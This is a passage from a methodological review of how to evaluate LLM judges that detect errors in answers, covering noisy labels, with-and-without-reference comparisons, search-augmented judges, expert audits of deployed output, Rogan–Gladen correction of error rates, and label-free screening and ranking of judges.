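The people who write the labels can also work with or without the correct answer. For the medical part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 exam questions and assess GPT-4's answer to it. The clinicians could search the internet and typically spent about half an hour per question, but they didn't see the exam's answer key. On 97 questions, neither clinician reached the answer in the key.

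When the clinicians disagreed with the answer key, the question may have been too hard for them, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, since most of the clinicians worked in Britain and the exam is American. If they had seen the key, they might have agreed with it, and nobody would have noticed the doubtful cases. Recchia and colleagues reported results only for the other 222 questions. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the hardest questions, so a judge's score on the rest may overstate how well it would do on difficult cases.

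Without the key, the clinicians could also be persuaded by the answer they were assessing. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them, but the clinician who assessed every question agreed with it on 69.1% of the first 149. After the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on this set, this clinician's agreement with it fell to 57.6% on the remaining questions, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians, who shared the second assessment, showed no such change.

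In the Open Proof Corpus, the human graders saw an official solution whenever one existed. This should help them find errors that they would otherwise miss, and former olympiad contestants are less likely than a weak model to reject a proof merely for taking another route. Two graders marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then

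0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5%. But graders who read the same official solution may make the same mistakes, and then the true error rate would be higher than their agreement suggests.

Later in the project, the graders also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, one of the models that Dekoninck and colleagues later tested as a judge. These lists could have pulled the labels towards o4-mini's opinions and raised its score, so the researchers compared its agreement with the graders before and after introducing the lists. They found no significant difference.

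Labels that come from a computer or an existing answer key can be wrong too. Nusrat read all nine answers from the four best models that had been marked wrong and found that four followed the official guidance where the test question contradicted it or left something unspecified. Balepur and colleagues describe an MMLU-Pro question whose correct answer is "zero" and whose supposedly wrong options include "does not change", which means the same thing. A judge that accepts "does not change" is right, but the test counts a missed error. Some of the missed errors Lin and colleagues recorded on MMLU-Pro may be of this kind.

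Wrong labels usually make a good judge look worse, especially when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and 5% of the labels are wrong among both flawed and correct answers, then about 47 of the flawed answers will be labeled "flawed", but so will about 47 of the 950 correct ones. Of the answers labeled "flawed", a perfect judge would flag only the half that really are, so its measured recall would be 50%. A test in which errors are as rare as in ordinary work therefore needs much more accurate labels than one in which half the answers are wrong.

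## Which evaluation designs give more valid results?

The right design depends on what researchers want to measure. They can measure how much a score depends on the reference answer by running the same judge on the same items with and without it. Finding out how many errors a deployed system makes requires experts to check a random sample of its output, including answers the judge passed. Other designs test narrower abilities. The cheapest designs only compare judges with one another, so they can't show whether any judge is right.

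### The same items with and without the reference

The researchers run the prompt that the deployed judge will use on a set of labelled answers. They then add the reference answer to the prompt, change nothing else, and run it again. This requires a second set of model calls but no new labels.

Using the same items keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison, and usually makes it more precise. Suppose a judge reads 200 flawed answers and flags 130 without the reference and 150 with it, so its recall rises from 0.65 to 0.75. It flags 26 answers only with the reference and 6 only without it. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of flawed answers, the standard error of the difference is

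√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 + 6 − 2) / 200 ≈ 0.027

The 95% interval for the 10-point gain then runs from about 5 to 15 points. Using two separate sets of 200 answers with the same recalls would widen it to about 1 to 19 points. The 6 answers are also worth reading, because the reference may have misled the judge on them.

Both conditions should include any source material that the deployed judge will have. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped much less on HaluEval's questions when the judge already had the supporting passage. They also ran all four news-summary conditions on the same day, which guards against changes to a hosted model between runs.

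A small difference between a judge's scores with and without the reference answer may mean that the judge found the errors without help or that it used the reference poorly, so researchers need to report both scores along with the difference. The difference also depends on the test items and the judge, so researchers can't subtract it from a score in another paper.

### Splitting the score by what the judge can solve

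To test how well a judge detects errors on questions it can't answer, researchers have it answer each question several times without seeing the candidate answer, and grade its attempts against the answer key. They then report recall and the false-positive rate separately for questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong.

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.85 on problems it can solve and 0.45 on the rest. If it can solve 80% of the test problems, its recall on the test will be 0.77. If it can solve only half of the problems in deployment, its recall there will be 0.65.

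*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) predicted how much a system gains from extra checking by a judge. On GPQA's science questions, predictions that used one average accuracy for the judge overstated the gain about twofold, while predictions that used each task's own rates came within 0.2 points of a simulation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found across 21 models that those better at solving a dataset also had higher F1 scores as judges, whether they checked their own answers or those of related or unrelated models.

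The split matters most when the judge has to solve the question to check the answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) therefore limits its solve-and-compare model to questions with a single answer, where the judge has no rubric or outside evidence.

The split has weaknesses. The judge should try each question more than once, because one lucky or unlucky attempt can put a question in the wrong group. The questions the judge fails are also harder in other ways, so not knowing the answer explains only part of the gap between the groups. On new work, nobody knows which group a question belongs to, and a team has to estimate the proportion in each group by having experts answer a sample.

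### Hiding the error and asking the judge to name it

When experts have marked where each error is, researchers can hide the marks, ask the judge to explain its verdict, and count an error as detected only if the explanation identifies it. This catches a judge that rejects the baker's solution but wrongly blames the multiplication. This design takes far more work than collecting yes-or-no labels because experts have to locate every error. Even when given a correct solution, o3 failed this test on about a fifth of the hard science questions in FindTheFlaws.

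Scoring also requires a judgement about whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Researchers usually use another model for this, which can see the experts' marks, and its mistakes affect the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to measure these mistakes. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

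Three false matches out of 94 dissimilar pairs matter a lot when real matches are rare. If the model called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be only about 2%, so more than half of the apparent matches would be false. With so few dissimilar pairs, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be from 1% to 9%, and at the upper end there might be no real matches. The check set should therefore contain many near misses, such as complaints about the right step for the wrong reason.

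Scoring a judge against the error that experts marked also penalises it for finding a real mistake they overlooked. Experts can correct this by reading a sample of the judge's complaints that didn't match the marked error.

### Letting the judge look things up

A judge model that can't answer a question from its training alone can sometimes find the answer by searching the web, running code or querying a database, while the reference answer stays hidden.

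Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, built a judge of this kind for short factual answers. It works in rounds:

1. The judge writes a search query. The first query comes from the question alone, so it doesn't assume that the candidate is right.
2. It gets up to three search results and summarises them.
3. It notes whether the evidence supports or contradicts the candidate and what is still missing.
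4. It uses these notes to write the next query.

After three rounds, the judge gives its verdict based on all its notes. The researchers compared the verdicts with the majority view of three graduate researchers, who could see the reference answers. These are the kappas when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to questions from AmbigQA, many of which are ambiguous, and HotpotQA:

| What the judge had | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
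|---|---|---|
| Question and candidate answer only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Results of one search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

One plain search produced at least half of the total improvement on both datasets. The gain was smaller for some other combinations. For instance, kappa rose only from 0.58 to 0.66 when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged GPT-3.5's answers to AmbigQA.

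Three rounds take ten model calls and three searches. This cost less than half a cent per answer at April 2026 prices but took about 26 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds for an ordinary verdict. A company that checks replies before users see them may not be able to wait that long.

The score depends on both the judge and its search engine. When Badshah and colleagues switched search engines, kappa on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Adding a fourth round of searching made the verdicts worse. The researchers also read 100 cases in which the judge disagreed with the human majority. In 32 of them, the judge had found accurate evidence but misinterpreted it or reasoned badly. In another 23, it had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing.

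Search can also leak the answer into a test. The questions in these datasets are public, so a search may turn up the dataset's own answer, which would be like putting the reference back in the prompt. Researchers can block pages that reproduce the test, or write new questions. They should also save the search results, because the web changes. One test question asked where a conference is being held "this year", and the answer that was correct in 2025 was wrong in 2026.

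### Training with answers and testing without them

Researchers can hide the answer during a test and still use answers to train the judge. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) use answers for training without asking anyone to mark individual steps.

Their method gives each step of a solution a label, true or false. The baker's solution has three steps, so there are eight ways to label it. For each one, a language model can calculate

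R(v) = P(labels v, followed by the correct answer | question and steps)

The researchers expect better labels to make the correct answer more probable. If the label for step 2 is "false", for example, the model should find "19 bags" more likely than if every label is "true". A solution with 13 steps has 8,192 possible labellings, so the method doesn't try them all. It flips one label at a time and accepts the change with probability

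min(1, (R(new) / R(old))^β)

The search keeps every change that raises R and some that lower it, which helps it escape from a poor starting point. A larger β makes it less likely to keep changes that lower R.

The search labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, depending on the model. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, it labelled only 61% to 75% correctly. Kim, Falet and colleagues suggest this is because marking a calculation as false doesn't supply the right number. The search used the correct answer in all of these tests, so the scores don't measure how well errors can be detected without it.

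The researchers therefore used the labels found by the search to train a separate detector, which never receives the answer. They trained it on 5,000 puzzles that each needed four deductions and tested it on shorter and longer ones. The version built on Qwen3-8B labelled about 96% of steps correctly on both three-deduction and five-deduction puzzles, compared with about 66% for the untrained model with an ordinary prompt. This is good evidence that a detector can apply what it learned from answers without being shown them, at least on this kind of puzzle.

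Tests with planted errors give weaker evidence about how well a detector finds ordinary mistakes. Kim, Falet and colleagues made flawed solutions by negating statements in correct proofs, and they used this process for both the training and test errors. A detector could learn to recognise errors made this way and still miss those that models make on their own. The researchers describe their results on these natural errors as preliminary. Anyone using this design should test the detector on natural errors in new questions, because it could rely on remembered answers to questions from its training set.

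### Checking a random sample of real output

All the designs so far use a test set, and deployment may differ from it in unforeseen ways. The most direct remedy is to have experts label a random sample of deployed output without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are flawed, and the judge flags 600 of the flawed answers and 900 of the correct ones. Experts who read only the 1,500 flagged answers will learn that 40% of the flags are right, but they will not see the 400 flawed answers that the judge missed.

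Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed everything in *Catching One in Five*, their study of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent was in commercial use, but a program simulated the customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check marked none as failed, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The cause was partly that the system's final pass-or-fail decision ignored the judge's notes. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the decision depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. Testing the judge alone would have missed this, so an audit should compare the experts' labels with the whole system's decisions.

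Experts' time is the main constraint, and evaluations need more of it as errors become rarer. A random sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 100 flawed ones if the error rate is 10%, but only about 10 if it is 1%, which is too few to measure recall well. A team can find more errors by including more flagged answers, as long as it still samples the unflagged ones and weights the results to match the full output.

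### From the flagged share to the true error rate

Once a team knows a judge's recall and false-positive rate, it can estimate how many answers are flawed from how many the judge flags. As in the earlier comparison of two models, the flagged share is recall × true error rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true error rate). Solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

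This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes the judge does better than random guessing, meaning its recall is higher than its false-positive rate.

Evaluators have to measure the judge's recall and false-positive rate in the condition in which it will work. Suppose the judge flags 15% of deployed answers. Its recall is 0.6 and its false-positive rate is 0.1 without the reference, compared with 0.95 and 0.02 with the reference.

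| Rates used | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld condition | (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) | 10% |
| Reference condition | (0.15 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) | 14% |

The deployed judge has no reference, so 10% is the right estimate. The 14% comes from treating most of the judge's false alarms as real errors. Using the reference rates can also make the estimate too low. If the judge flagged 45% of answers, the withheld rates would give 70% and the reference rates only 46%, because the reference rates understate how many errors the judge misses.

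Even with the right rates, the estimate can be very uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance. Let p be the flagged share among n deployed answers, θ the estimated error rate, r the recall measured on m₁ flawed answers, and f the false-positive rate measured on m₀ correct ones. Then

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (r − f)

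With 10,000 deployed answers and a test set of 100 flawed and 100 correct answers, the standard error in the example is 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval around the estimate of 10% runs from about 0% to 21%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so labelling more correct answers would narrow the interval much more than labelling more flawed ones.

If the labelled answers are a random sample of the deployed output, the team may not need the correction. With 1,000 such labels, the corrected estimate would have an interval of about 6% to 14%, while counting the errors the experts found would give about 8% to 12%. By the condition that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive, a judge has to be right about 93% of the time on both flawed and correct answers for the correction to beat counting at an error rate of 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot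 Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier period or a specially built test set. It still works if errors are now rarer, provided that the judge's recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. Those rates may well change if another model writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured recall minus the false-positive rate for judges grading two models' biology answers. For the judge Mistral Large, the difference was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In his case study, using one model's rates to correct both could make the better model look worse, and the interval could exclude the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately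 for each model before deciding whether the models can share one set of rates.

The formula can also give an impossible result. If the judge in the example flagged only 5% of answers, the estimated error rate would be −10%, which would suggest that the false-positive rate has changed or that the team measured it badly. When a check never flags anything, as in the food-ordering study, its recall and false-positive rate are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. No correction can then recover the error rate, so somebody has to read the conversations.

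### Comparing judges without any labels

Experts are expensive, so evaluators may want to choose an LLM judge by its agreement with other judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* with five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Three were models that a university could run itself, and two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges scored 1,200 responses on seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

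The researchers checked the scores for missing or invalid values, then measured how closely each local judge's ranking of the responses agreed with the commercial judges' rankings. They kept a local judge if, on at least four of the seven qualities, its agreement with the commercial judges was indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each met this standard on six qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B met it on one. The researchers later checked whether judges favoured their own model family and whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on the judge.

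This screening found that some of the coach's responses had run on into repeated or made-up text until they hit the length limit, and that GPT-6.1 Sol rated these slightly more complete than normal ones. The average correctness score for the same version of the coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, but every judge scored the two versions within 0.04 of each other. Comparing scores from different judges would therefore mostly measure how strict the judges were.

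Passing the screening is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. The commercial judges' rankings correlated at only 0.34 to 0.58, so the standard was low, and "not distinguishable" can mean that the data were too noisy to show a difference. For correctness and completeness, the judges also had a reference response that Claude had written and no expert had checked. DeShong and colleagues say that the screening only narrows the choice of judges before experts grade the responses, which hasn't happened yet.

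Statistical ranking makes better use of disagreement. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) have many judges choose between pairs of responses and estimate the quality of each model and the reliability of each judge together. If models i and j have qualities sᵢ and sⱼ, judge k prefers model i with probability

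σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

γₖ describes how sharply the judge distinguishes between models. When the difference in quality is 1, a judge with a γₖ of 3 prefers the better model 95% of the time, while one with a γₖ of 0.05 chooses almost at random. The method gives the second judge very little weight.

On Chatbot Arena, the resulting ranking of 20 models correlated at 0.996 with a ranking based on people's votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. That is a useful gain, but a good ranking of models doesn't show how many errors a judge catches. Xu and colleagues also warn that γ measures how well a judge fits the method's inferred ranking, not whether the judge is correct. The method assumes that judges err independently once it accounts for quality and reliability.

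That assumption fails when judges share a mistake, and no calculation that uses only their verdicts can detect the failure. If five judges all pass the baker's incorrect solution, their verdicts are the same as they would be if the solution were correct. Adding more judges with the same weakness makes the result look more certain without making it more likely to be right.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text. Three ordinary language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with about 50.3% expected if errors were independent. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied pairs of judges choosing between two responses. The judges agreed on 92.2% of their stable comparisons of the responses' individual attributes when both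 their choices matched the reference label, and on 90.9% when both went against it. High agreement on attributes therefore gives almost no indication of whether two judges are both right or both wrong.

Stability has the same limitation, because a judge that gives the same verdict ten times may be making the same mistake each time. Statistics borrowed from school testing can mislead in another way. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with a common measure of a test's internal consistency. The measure was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, which contained errors, and 0.523 for perfect verdicts on the same answers. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed, changing only the mix of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68, so it mostly reflected the test set.

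Label-free methods are still a sensible way to discard judges that return invalid scores or behave erratically. To identify accurate judges, researchers need at least some labels from people who don't rely on the judges.

### Matching the design to the purpose

| Purpose | Design | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much the reference adds | Same items with and without it | Labelled answers and a correct reference |
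| Predict results on harder questions | Split by whether the judge can solve the question | An answer key and several attempts by the judge |
| Check that the judge rejects answers for the right reason | Hide the marked error and score the explanation | Expert marks and a tested matching model |
| Test a judge that can search or run code | Give it the same tools in the test | Labels, saved evidence and a check for leaked answers |
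| Build a detector for work without known answers | Train with answers, test without them | New test questions with natural errors |
| Estimate the error rate in deployment | Expert audit of a random sample | Expert time, including for unflagged answers |
| Discard unusable judges before an audit | Screening by validity, agreement and stability | Several judges, but no labels |
| Rank models when labels are scarce | Ranking that weights judges by reliability | Many comparisons and judges with different weaknesses |

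A paper that reports how well a judge detects errors should disclose:

- the full prompt for each condition, including any instruction that implies an error exists
- which reference answers, solutions, marking schemes and source material the judge received, and who wrote and checked them
- whether true labels affected the procedure, for example by deciding which answers the judge read or when a system stopped revising
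- which tools the judge could use, what they could reach and when the researchers ran them
- whether the judge's training included the test questions or their answers
- what any matching or scoring model saw, and how often it was wrong
- which of these inputs the deployed judge will lack
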